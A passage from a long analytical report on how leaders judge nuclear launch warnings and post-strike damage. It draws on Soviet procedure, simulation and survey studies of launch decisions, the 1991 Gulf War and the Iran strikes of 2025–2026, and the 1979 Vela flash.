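A false alarm was much less dangerous under the Soviet procedure. At worst, the leaders might have responded by sending the preliminary command, and Podvig thinks the threshold for doing so was not especially high. A mistaken launch would also have required a false report of nuclear explosions. Glare on a satellite cannot produce such a report, and an explosion is far easier to confirm than an approaching missile.

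This protection meant accepting heavy losses. In one document, Soviet planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack. They accepted this because the remaining launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The leaders might not survive either, so the preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main post. A system called Perimeter could then launch special rockets that broadcast the order directly to the silos.

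Whether Russia still works this way is uncertain. Its published 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads both as allowing launch on warning. He suspects that the basic procedure has not changed, because the reasons for it have not, and that Russia may have published the statements partly to keep an attacker uncertain. His view is plausible, but he infers it from geography and old documents.

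### A president for eight minutes

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation to observe what people do when only minutes remain. They named it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's identification codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021.

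In the simulation, each participant takes the oath as president and then learns of an incoming nuclear strike. Advisers say that American land-based missiles will soon be destroyed and offer three ways to retaliate. The participant also hears that the warning could be false. A reporter who tried the simulation was advised to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he died. The simulation ends when a military aide shows the codes needed for the order, and participants never learn what happened next.

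Public accounts disagree about how many people launched. One figure is 90% of 79 participants, or about 71 people. Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds, which would be about 53. The higher figure fits better with what Kütt said while the study was under way. In a December 2021 news report, reproduced in ISPR's *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, he said most participants had picked "an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond".

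Kütt's remark also suggests how both numbers could be right. Perhaps two-thirds chose to escalate, a further group retaliated in a more limited way, and about a tenth did nothing, but this is a guess. The transcripts of participants' actions and interviews could settle the matter. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited them in a public archive, with release set for December 2025. Until someone publishes a count from them, we can safely say only that at least two-thirds launched.

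In a seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt write that their results cast doubt on how far any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making. A high launch rate alone does not establish that, because someone who believes the attack is real and does not want to lose the missiles has a reason to fire them. The stronger evidence is that people launched their land-based missiles after hearing that the alarm might be false, even though other American forces could also retaliate later. Weiner's explanation, in Riles's summary, is that people under pressure fall back on institutional habits and protect military assets instead of lives.

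The participants were not presidents, and no lives depended on their decisions. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, and the observations can describe what people did but not what caused it. The three options participants were given did not include waiting, so anyone who wanted to wait had to think of it themselves, which may explain part of the result.

### How the list of options changes the answer

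Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was a listed option than when they saw only nuclear strikes with different death tolls. Many of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people wanted to hold back but, when every listed option was a strike, lacked the presence of mind to refuse them all. The launch rate in the virtual-reality study therefore depends partly on which options participants were shown.

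A larger set of experiments shows that the options offered affect what people choose, even when restraint is always one of them. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults in 2024. They read about a ground war against Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war and lose a stated number of American troops, or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half were told it would kill 2 million. Later, both groups chose again, with the ground war and both strikes available.

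| Share who preferred a nuclear strike | First saw the strike killing 100,000 | First saw the strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One strike on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Both strikes on offer | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Support in the second group rose by 12.4 percentage points once a less deadly strike was available. Stable preferences could explain part of that rise, because a person might accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million. But they can't explain the gap of almost eight points in the second row, where both groups had the same three options and the strike each saw first was chosen at random. People who had first considered 2 million deaths found 100,000 easier to accept, and one wrote that the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain".

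Scientific American calls this the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes another look better. Slovic and colleagues disagree, because the option they added for this group was the less terrible one. The larger strike, which they added for the first group, would be a true decoy, but overall support in that group barely changed.

The number of American troops at risk affected participants' support for a nuclear strike more than the number of Iranians who would die. Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the article mentioned no troop losses to 50% when it predicted 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. With 100 troops at risk, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike, whichever death toll they had read. Participants who favoured harsh punishment at home, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to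 support a strike as those who did not.

These surveys are about starting a nuclear war rather than responding to an alarm. The participants were members of the public who took part for a small payment and had no deadline. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a president would decide. The effect of presentation transfers best, because a president with 12 minutes would also choose from a list prepared by someone else, with casualty figures beside each entry. An adviser could unintentionally sway the decision by adding or leaving out a line.

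Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. Any way of presenting the options influences the choice, so this one would probably also make leaders somewhat more likely to hold back when an attack is real. But nobody can recall a missile, while a leader who waits can still retaliate if some forces and the means to command them survive.

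Anger could work against restraint. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* reports that 89% of a military sample expected to feel high anger after a significant escalation, while only 29% expected high fear. People predict their own emotions imperfectly, but these figures give reason to doubt that fear would restrain most officers.

Unlike surveys, wargames let people argue in teams. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players to learn how cyber weapons might affect nuclear decisions. Some teams could attack the enemy's nuclear command network, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Uncertainty about their own networks gave players no immediate reason to strike first, contrary to the common fear that a government unsure whether its weapons will still work would hurry to use them. The greater danger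 came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon, because they were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Worryingly, vulnerable teams did consider giving launch authority to subordinates or machines. Players in a game risk nothing, but the result is a reason not to assume that a leader who feels more certain is a safer one.

### When leaders see what they expect

The best-known account of how leaders misread each other is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He argued that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already expect. Jervis saw some sense in this, because nobody can interpret scattered facts without some idea of what they mean, and scientists also keep a good theory when one result contradicts it. But people who don't notice they are doing this treat evidence that merely fits their belief as proof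 of it, even when it would fit the opposite belief equally well. Jervis also thought that leaders see other governments as more united and deliberate than they are, and so mistake accidents and confusion for plans.

A leader with good reason to expect an attack should take an alarm more seriously. But if the leader also lets that expectation change how they interpret the next piece of evidence, they count it twice.

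Suppose that in a crisis the invented infrared satellites described earlier give an alarm that is about 91% likely to be real. The radars, which should detect 99% of real attacks, detect nothing. This lowers the chance of an attack to about 9%. But a leader who expects war may assume that the enemy is jamming the radars. If the leader therefore disregards the lack of a radar detection, the estimate stays at 91%.

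The jamming explanation might be right, since a real attacker could well jam radars. If half of all real attacks began with successful jamming, the probability of an attack would be about 83% even though the radars detected nothing. The leader's belief about jamming should be judged by when it was formed. An intelligence estimate written before the crisis is legitimate evidence, but a theory that someone thinks of only when the radars fail to confirm the alarm is more likely to be a way of protecting the first conclusion. A government could guard against this by writing down in advance which observations would count against an attack, and how strongly. The officers who rejected the alarm of June 1980 did have observations that counted against an attack, but it was peacetime and they were not expecting one.

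Jervis's account also explains why leaders dismiss true warnings. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion because he did not believe Hitler would attack yet, and he saw the preparations as bluff or pressure. Telling leaders to be sceptical of alarms is therefore not a complete remedy, because it replaces one expectation with another.

His theory describes only a tendency. It does not predict how strongly a particular president would hold a belief or how much contrary evidence would change it. The crew of the Vincennes fits the theory well, since they expected an attack and read a climbing aircraft as a descending one. But in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer doubted his screen despite the high tension that year.

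### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Supporters of automation argue that software can assess an attack in seconds, leaving the president the minutes that people would have used. In the time budget, cutting assessment from four minutes to one would give the president 15 minutes instead of 12. Officers took five to eight minutes to dismiss several past alarms, so three extra minutes could easily determine whether they told the president that they thought an alarm was false or that they did not know yet.

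But software can shorten only part of the four minutes. A radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, and officers still need time to find the president and connect the call. If they contact the president as soon as the software has scored the infrared data, they gain time mainly by not waiting for the second sensor. The president then has more time, but weaker evidence for the first few minutes.

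Critics reply that institutions use up whatever time they save. The history of warning systems partly supports this. Satellites and forward radars gave the United States several more minutes of notice, which let it launch before impact but also set a deadline for deciding. Soviet leaders had less notice and planned to decide after the explosions. Richter and Tom's account of China, which is improving its sensors and developing the ability to launch on warning, suggests that better warning could again make a faster launch posture possible.

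It need not happen every time, because posture is a choice, but the choice is hard to reverse. Brown and Lewis recount that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both promised as candidates to take missiles off high alert, then kept them there as president. Obama's review concluded that an adversary might attack in a crisis before the United States had finished putting its missiles back on alert. Brown and Lewis also cite Scott Sagan's view that forces on alert form a "tightly coupled" system, with plans for very rapid reactions and little slack for improvisation. In such a system, an earlier answer is likely to start the next step earlier.

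The other objection is that people may trust a fast answer so much that they don't use the time it saves to check it. Students in Skitka's study often followed wrong advice that their own instruments contradicted, and a president would have no instruments to check. If software reports 99% confidence in the first minute, advisers may spend the remaining time on how to retaliate instead of on whether the attack is real. The wargames support this objection, since confidence made players bolder.

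Neither objection shows that faster analysis is harmful. Rejecting false alarms quickly and correctly would keep most of them from reaching the president, and where missiles can arrive in seven minutes, fast analysis may be the only kind of check that can finish in time. The saved minutes are most likely to help if a rule reserves them for a particular task, such as having an officer who has not seen the software's score examine the original sensor data. Without such a rule, the minutes will probably go to whoever is under the most pressure, which in an apparent attack means the people preparing the response.

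Leaders with 12 minutes to decide would gain far more time from a later deadline than from software that speeds up the analysis. Brown and Lewis propose that the president order the military to plan and exercise on the assumption that retaliation would follow days after an attack. Some forces would stay on alert, so there would be no dangerous race to make them ready again. The president would have time to confirm the attack and establish its size and who had launched it. The plan relies on submarines surviving, which is likely, and on the president and the communications network surviving or having working substitutes, which is less certain. It would also mean accepting the possible loss of most land-based missiles. For a country with a secure force at sea, that is a much smaller loss than a nuclear war started by mistake.

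### What pledges of human control leave out

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not. These promises rule out a system in which a computer detects an attack and fires in response on its own.

Pledges that a person will give the launch order do not cover the steps before the decision. Software may still discard sensor data that would have cast doubt on an alarm, merge the rest into one score, and draft the list of options with casualty figures. The pledges also do not affect how soon the order must be given. A country can keep its pledge and still launch on warning, with a person approving within minutes a conclusion that no one has had time to check.

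Such pledges also don't necessarily settle which human decides. Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed letting Perimeter's reserve command post launch automatically once all its conditions were met. Podvig finds that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way, so a person would still have had to judge the situation. But that person could have been an officer in a bunker, cut off from every political leader, and outsiders don't know how much discretion he would have had. A country that missiles could reach within minutes would be in a similar position if it delegated authority because its leader had no time to decide.

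Leaders may also see an advantage in giving up control. A threat to launch is more believable if the leader cannot back down, just as a driver in a game of chicken is more believable after throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. There was some evidence in each of the three studies that an automated launch system made a threat more credible or more effective, though the results were not consistent. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do under a real threat, but they suggest that leaders would be most tempted to break a pledge of human control in a crisis, when they might gain something by doing so and a false alarm would be hardest to recognise.

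## What can be known about damage after a strike

A leader who has ordered a strike needs to know what it achieved before deciding whether to order another. The leader usually has more time for this than for judging a missile warning, but the evidence is often poorer, because radar can locate a missile but no sensor can count the launchers an enemy still has in its tunnels.

### Physical, functional and system damage

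Analysts assess damage at three levels. Physical damage is what the weapon broke, functional damage is what the target can no longer do, and system damage is what the enemy can no longer do even with repairs, spare equipment and other sites. Brian O'Neill, who teaches intelligence at Georgia Tech, explains the distinction in *What Counts as a Win?*, a Just Security essay on the American strikes of June 2025.

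| Level | Question | Main sources | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Did the weapon hit, and what did it break? | Cockpit and drone video, satellite images | Hours or days for a building above ground |
| Functional | Can the target still do its job? | Repeated images, intercepted signals, informants | Days or weeks, and longer for underground sites |
| System | What can the enemy still do? | All of these, plus the enemy's behaviour, captured equipment and inspections | Weeks to years |

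These waits are rough estimates from recent wars, not official deadlines.

Assessments of one target can differ across the three levels. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, gives examples from wartime assessments. One air-defence radar was only half degraded but no longer worked. A bomb hit a highway bridge directly and put it out of use, but the Iraqis rerouted the traffic. The strike on the bridge succeeded at the first two levels but may have achieved little at the third.

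Overhead images are best at showing physical damage. A satellite photograph can show a collapsed roof, but not whether the machines in the basement still run, whether the owner removed them before the strike, or whether another factory makes the same parts. Images can mislead even about physical damage. In 1991, some satellites photographed targets before a delayed strike had taken place, and others photographed only the undamaged side of a building.

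Analysts judge whether a target still works by looking for signs of activity, such as vehicles at a gate or radar transmissions. These signs are ambiguous, because a silent radar may be broken or switched off. In Syria, American and allied analysts often concluded from overhead images that a strike had killed only fighters, but the images did not show who was inside the building, and local sources later reported many civilian deaths.

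Drones can watch a target for longer and from several sides. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Washington Times (2026) that a Reaper drone can circle a building and show whether it is mostly intact. This requires control of the air and a willingness to lose some drones. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but neither they nor drones can show damage inside a mountain.

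### The 1991 Gulf War

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, produced three kinds of damage report during the war. Phase I reports, which analysts gave orally, stated only whether the strike had hit its target. Phase II reports described the damage in more detail, using images. For Phase III reports, analysts combined all available intelligence to judge whether the target still worked and whether to strike it again. Even Phase III reports covered one target at a time, so the phases do not correspond exactly to the three levels of damage.

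GAO compared the phase III reports with records of the strikes. Of the 862 strategic targets in the strike records, DIA had assessed only 357, or 41%. GAO rated the strikes on 53% of all 432 targets with a phase III report as fully successful, meaning that the target no longer worked and needed no further strike. Some of the other 47% may have been out of action too, because GAO put a target in this group whenever the evidence was insufficient. Nobody checked most of the reports on the ground after the war.

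| Subject | Earlier claim | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks of the Republican Guard's armoured divisions | Nearly half destroyed before the ground war | About 21% destroyed |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites | 16 of 21 known sites destroyed | Nuclear programme virtually intact |
| Bombs from F-117 stealth aircraft | 80% hit their targets | 55–80% hit their targets |

The damage in the first row was disputed during the war. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, estimated damage to the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, from pilots' reports and operational statistics. CIA analysts saw far less damage in satellite images. According to Just Security, the ground campaign settled the dispute in the CIA's favour, because many of the tanks could still fight.

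The CIA's postwar study supports that view but also shows that the error was uneven. Using aerial photographs, the CIA estimated that aircraft had destroyed 43% of the 2,665 tanks in 12 Iraqi divisions before the ground war. The average was 48% in the nine regular army divisions, close to what Central Command had claimed for the Guard. Even these figures may be too high, because the CIA counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed by aircraft, including any that had broken down or been abandoned.

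Army investigators examined 163 tanks left behind in the war zone. The Iraqis had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which only 28 came from air-launched weapons. The investigators inspected whatever tanks they could find, so the sample may not be typical, but the findings are another reason to doubt the highest claims for air power.

Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* argues instead that intelligence analysts were incompetent and Central Command was right. Its evidence is that Iraq lost 3,700 of its 4,280 main battle tanks, or 86%. But *FinalReport Overview*, an account of the war, attributes the losses in a similar Central Command estimate, about 3,800 tanks, to air and ground attack together. A combined total cannot show how many tanks aircraft had destroyed before the ground war began. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine,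 Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who planned the air campaign, concluded at the time from pilots' reports and cockpit video that the weak results against Iraqi ground forces were not entirely a reporting problem.

High damage figures for known weapons sites can hide a failure to destroy the wider weapons programme. American planners knew of fewer than 15% of Iraq's nuclear facilities, so aircraft could not attack the rest. The chemical and biological programmes took longer to uncover. The DIA estimated that strikes had cut chemical weapons production by 75%, but Iraq later admitted to still having 150,000 chemical munitions. It did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995, four years after the war.

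The F-117 figures depend on what counts as an attempt. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, which lowered the possible hit rate to between 55% and 80% of the bombs dropped. Crews released a bomb on only 75% of planned strikes, so a planned strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting. The Pentagon's 98% success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles measured successful launches. A later study counted a Tomahawk as a hit even if it struck the dirt nearby and only fragments reached the target.

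Physical damage was also a poor guide to what Iraq could still do. The CIA estimated that strikes put more than 90% of Iraq's oil-refining capacity out of action. Iraqi ground forces still had enough fuel in stock for weeks or months. Attacks on bridges and roads cut the daily capacity of the supply routes to the war zone by about 90%, but most Iraqi units remained adequately supplied, partly because about 90% of the 300,000 tons of ammunition already in the war zone survived until the ground war.

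The Iraqi air force offered no effective opposition after the first few days of the 1991 Gulf War, because its commanders chose to hide their aircraft or send them to Iran. At the end of the war, 313 of its 724 aircraft were still intact and in Iraq, where they could threaten the country's neighbours later.

### Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025

On June 22, 2025, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours, before the intelligence agencies had released any assessment, President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme.

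A preliminary DIA assessment, which soon leaked, was much less favourable. The agency judged, with low confidence, that the most heavily fortified sites remained structurally intact and that Iran had moved its enriched uranium. It had not yet coordinated this judgement with the other agencies. CIA director John Ratcliffe then cited "a body of credible intelligence" that the programme had been severely damaged. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said the enrichment sites would take years to rebuild.

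These statements contradicted one another less than the public argument suggested. Bombs can severely damage a site without collapsing its underground halls, and a country can lose the use of its enrichment plants but keep the uranium they produced. Evidence of severe damage at three sites did not establish that the whole programme had been "obliterated". The DIA assessment was also weak evidence, as the agency acknowledged, but the officials who dismissed it did not publish their own level of confidence or the evidence for it.

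Defense.info objects that DIA used overhead images to judge blast and pressure effects that its analysts did not understand. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that the equipment survived, because an explosion in a closed tunnel could wreck delicate machinery and leave little trace on the surface. But it is equally hard to confirm from above that the machinery was wrecked, and damage to the machinery would not account for uranium that Iran had already moved elsewhere.

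Nine months later, the main uncertainty was still the whereabouts of about 900 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The Washington Times reported in March 2026 that analysts widely believed the strikes had set the programme back by at least a year without destroying it. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the attack had "considerably rolled back" the programme but that a lot had survived. He said his agency could determine the condition of the surviving equipment only when its inspectors returned.

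### Missiles and launchers in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel began a larger campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Officials have since published counts of targets struck and estimates of weapons remaining, which are easy to confuse. The target counts below come from The Washington Times, i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* and World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). The estimates of remaining weapons come from The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* and World Israel News.

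| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Central Command | Targets of all kinds struck | More than 9,000 |
| After five weeks of war | Pentagon | Targets of all kinds struck | More than 11,000 |
| April | White House | Ballistic missile targets struck | More than 450 |
| April | DIA | Missiles and attack drones remaining | Thousands |
| Early November | Western intelligence, through Bloomberg | Ballistic missiles remaining | At least 1,700 |
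| Mid-November | US officials, through The Wall Street Journal | Missiles remaining | 1,500 to 2,500 |

A missile target could be a factory, a tunnel entrance or a single launcher, so striking 450 targets does not mean destroying 450 missiles or launchers. Brad Bowman, a former Army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also warns against treating "struck", "damaged" and "destroyed" as the same thing. Iran can repair a damaged site, sometimes quickly.

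According to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, the White House claimed in April that the campaign had destroyed more than 85% of Iran's defence industry and "razed" its missile arsenal. That same month, DIA told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. The November estimates alone would not disprove the White House's claim, because Iran had seven months to rebuild. DIA's statement is stronger evidence because it describes the arsenal at about the time of the claim.

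The latest estimate of Iran's missile stockpile is uncertain. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, says that such figures can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information. Iran keeps its stockpile secret and uses several manufacturers, and outsiders don't know how many missiles it can still assemble from parts stored underground.

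The public figures are hard to reconcile. US officials' lower figure of 1,500 missiles is supposed to be more than half of Iran's estimated pre-war stockpile, which would therefore have been under 3,000. Bloomberg reported that Iran had launched more than 2,200 missiles since February and was building about 50 a month. Starting with 3,000 missiles, subtracting 2,200 and adding eight and a half months of production at that rate leaves about 1,225, which is below 1,500 even if the strikes destroyed none.

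Iran would have needed about 3,275 missiles at the start to end with 1,500, plus one more for every missile destroyed on the ground. The pre-war estimate may have been too low, Iran may have assembled many more missiles from stored parts, or the figures may cover different types of missile. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, nobody can calculate from the public numbers what share of the arsenal the strikes destroyed.

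The November figures also leave out launchers, which determine how many missiles Iran can fire at once. i24NEWS, citing a New York Times report on US intelligence, says Iranian crews could get some launchers in fortified sites working again within hours of a strike. The Pentagon said its campaign had reduced the rate of Iranian missile fire. Iran may have fired less because it had lost launchers or because it was saving its missiles.

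In 1991 a similar drop in Iraq's Scud missile launches misled people. Launches fell from about five a day to one a day after the first ten days, and the Pentagon credited its hunt for the mobile launchers. But launches rose again to three a day in the last week of the war. GAO found no consistent relationship between the number of launches and the number of aircraft hunting for Scuds, and nobody confirmed that any mobile launcher had been destroyed.

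An estimate can look better supported than it is when several news stories repeat it. The Jerusalem Post, Hindustan Times and World Israel News all took the range of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles from the same Wall Street Journal report. An October report by the Congressional Research Service cited a DIA assessment in almost the same words that DIA had used in April, so it was probably not a new finding. The Israeli military's estimate of more than 1,500 missiles may be more independent, unless the two governments shared intelligence.

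### Why early estimates go wrong

Rock and concrete hide functional damage. A strike can collapse the entrances to a missile tunnel without damaging the missiles. The site is then out of use only until someone digs it out, so a damage estimate that was correct on the day of the strike can be wrong a month later. World Israel News reports that later satellite images showed Iran had dug out the entrances at some sites.

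When analysts mistake destroyed decoys for real weapons, they underestimate how many weapons survive. Suppose an enemy has 100 real launchers and analysts count 60 as destroyed. If 30 of those 60 were decoys, 70 launchers survive instead of 40. US intelligence officials think that many of the sites struck in Iran in 2026 contained decoys.

An enemy that expects an attack can also move its weapons beforehand. Iran spread its launchers and drone equipment across the country before the 2026 war and kept moving launchers during it, according to The Spokesman-Review. A bomb may then destroy the intended building and achieve almost nothing. Images from before the strike can show that the weapons were moved, but only if a satellite or drone was observing the site at the right time.

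Pilots see a target for a few seconds, often from high up and through dust or smoke. In 1991 they told GAO that they sometimes could not distinguish a tank from a truck, or see whether another aircraft had already hit it. Two pilots could therefore claim the same tank. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks. A ground team later confirmed hits on 93 but found only 26 completely destroyed. The pilots' count was about 30% higher than the number hit and more than four times the number destroyed.

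Analysts who rely on images can make the opposite mistake and miss real damage, because a tank with a burnt-out interior may look whole from above. Pilots' reports and image analysis are most useful as a check on each other. If the pilots' total is far above the analysts', the true figure may lie between them, and inspecting even a small random sample of targets on the ground would help more than further argument about the totals. Software can examine more images than people can, but it misses the same kinds of damage.

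Pressure for a quick verdict makes all these errors worse. Commanders need to choose the next day's targets, and political leaders want to announce a success. In 1991, planners frustrated with slow and incomplete assessments relied increasingly on cockpit video, which shows a bomb's impact more clearly than the target's remaining capability. O'Neill also describes officials distorting estimates. American officers in Vietnam undercounted enemy militia to show progress, and during the Obama administration analysts complained that Central Command had pressed them for a more optimistic account of the campaign against the Islamic State.

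A leader who has publicly declared a target destroyed has a further reason to reject later evidence that it survived. Early damage estimates do the least harm when officials state how confident they are and when they will next review the estimate.

### Striking again or stopping

A leader who overestimates the damage from a strike will think the enemy has lost weapons it still has. The leader may then stop the attack too early, demand too little in negotiations, or move air defences elsewhere. Officers who think the enemy has no missiles left may also be slow to believe a warning that one is on its way.

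Underestimating damage leads to unnecessary strikes, which use up weapons, endanger pilots and civilians, and can prolong a war. During the Gulf War, officers normally kept a target on the list if the damage assessment was missing or inconclusive. GAO thought this may partly explain why aircraft dropped an average of about 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed.

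The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses* reported that air strikes on Iraq's power stations destroyed far more generating capacity than planned, partly because of poor damage assessment. GAO adds that planners had wanted to hit only transformers and switching equipment, to avoid long-term damage, but that pilots, who may not have known this, hit the generator halls. Generating capacity fell from about 9,500 megawatts to 2,500 within days, and eventually to about 1,000.

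The reasoning behind an alarm threshold applies here too. If a second strike would certainly succeed, it is worth ordering when:

chance that the target still works × harm from leaving it > cost of striking again

If there is a 10% chance that a target still works, another strike is justified only if leaving a working target alone would do more than ten times as much harm as the strike. A launcher aimed at a city might meet that test, while an old supply truck would not. The harm from striking again includes the risk of widening the war, which may outweigh the price of the bombs.

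Deciding whether to resume a whole campaign is harder, because the leader has to judge the enemy's remaining strength as well as individual targets. In April 2026 some Western officials thought two or three more weeks of strikes would eliminate Iran's military capabilities, while others thought it would take longer and might still fail. By November, US officials were saying Iran's recovery had influenced Trump's thinking about whether to attack again. Estimates of 1,500 and 2,500 missiles may have similar implications for that decision, since either number would allow a large attack on American bases and allies. A leader can sometimes act sensibly on a very uncertain estimate if every figure in its range supports the same choice.

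### How satellites recognise a nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion in the air is easier to recognise than most conventional damage because it produces two flashes of light in quick succession. X-rays from the weapon heat the surrounding air into a fireball, which causes the first flash. The shock wave then forms a glowing, opaque shell that hides the hotter gas inside, so the brightness drops. As the shell expands and cools, it becomes transparent, and the light from inside escapes in a second, longer flash.

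The timing of the second flash indicates the size of the explosion. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), a US government handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, gives this approximation for explosions at low altitude:

time to the second peak = 0.0417 × W^0.44 seconds

Here W is the yield, the energy of the explosion in kilotons of TNT. The second peak comes after about 0.04 seconds for a 1-kiloton weapon and 0.3 seconds for a 100-kiloton one. Satellites record the light with bhangmeters, sensors that measure brightness many times during each flash. Lightning and reflected sunlight can be very bright, but they rarely brighten, fade and brighten again with this timing.

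The United States carries such sensors on its GPS satellites, among others, along with detectors for X-rays and for the radio pulse from an explosion. When several satellites detect the same explosion, computers can calculate its position from small differences in the signals' arrival times. An underground explosion produces no visible double flash, so analysts rely on seismic waves.

### The Vela detection of 1979

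On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash from the direction of the remote ocean south of Africa. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere and space. The signal resembled that of a nuclear explosion of a few kilotons at most. No government admitted to a test, though suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

The satellites' record favoured an explosion, since all 41 double flashes they had recorded earlier came from confirmed nuclear tests. But that record is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a false-detection rate of up to about 7%. The satellite that recorded this flash was also more than ten years old, and its radio-pulse detector had failed, so it could not confirm the flash with a different kind of sensor.

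A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two bhangmeters gave different readings of the second flash's brightness, and the panel did not expect that kind of difference from a distant source. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. American aircraft that searched for radioactive debris found none.

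Many government scientists disagreed with the panel. In two papers from 2017 and 2018, Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer argued that the bhangmeters' readings had also differed during confirmed explosions, and that most debris from a meteoroid would have flown out of the sensors' view. They also cited traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep and reports of underwater sound consistent with an explosion. Each finding is open to dispute, but together they make an explosion the more likely explanation.

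The flash of 1979 shows that even a distinctive signal can remain in dispute for decades if it comes from one ageing satellite. Officers would usually have better evidence in a nuclear attack. The explosions would probably be larger, several satellites could detect them, and radars might already have tracked the missiles to the same places. As in 1979, however, a detonation signal would not show who had built or fired the weapon.

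### What a leader could learn with damaged sensors

Nuclear explosions could destroy the radars, ground stations and communications lines that a leader relies on to assess the damage. Satellites in high orbits might survive but be unable to deliver their data. The most useful information might be what the warning system recorded before the first explosion, especially the number of incoming missiles and their predicted impact points.

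Detonation reports would show which predicted impacts had occurred. If radars had tracked two warheads towards a base but satellites detected only one explosion, one warhead might have failed, or the second track might have been a duplicate. Officers could calculate the probable damage to a building or silo from the position, height and yield of the explosion. This would be an estimate, because nobody would have seen the target. A leader would need to know which entries on a damage list were observations and which were calculations.

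Silence from a base would be weaker evidence of its destruction if the attack had also damaged communications. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attack has destroyed a base, and that a destroyed base never answers. If a surviving base would fail to answer only 5% of the time, silence raises the chance that the base is gone to about 95%. If damaged communications would prevent 60% of surviving bases from answering, silence raises it to only about 63%. A leader who treated every silent base as lost would then greatly overestimate the damage.

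Missile submarines are even harder to account for, because they normally avoid transmitting so that an enemy cannot find them. Leaders could infer almost nothing from their silence about whether they had survived, and would have to rely on what they knew before the attack about how well the submarines could hide.

Leaders would know even less about the effect of their own retaliation. Satellites might confirm that their warheads had exploded where intended, but smoke and dust could hide the targets, and mobile launchers might have left before the warheads arrived. A leader deciding whether to stop could have a fairly accurate count of the explosions on both sides but almost no idea how many weapons the enemy had left.

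## How well software reads damage from images

After a large bombing campaign, analysts may have to compare before-and-after images of thousands of buildings. Software can do this far faster than people, and the best published models label most buildings correctly. They do much worse when a strike hits one building and leaves its neighbours standing. Small error rates can also add up to a badly wrong total. Most of the research concerns natural disasters. Even for these, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts still produce most damage maps by eye.

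### From two images to a count

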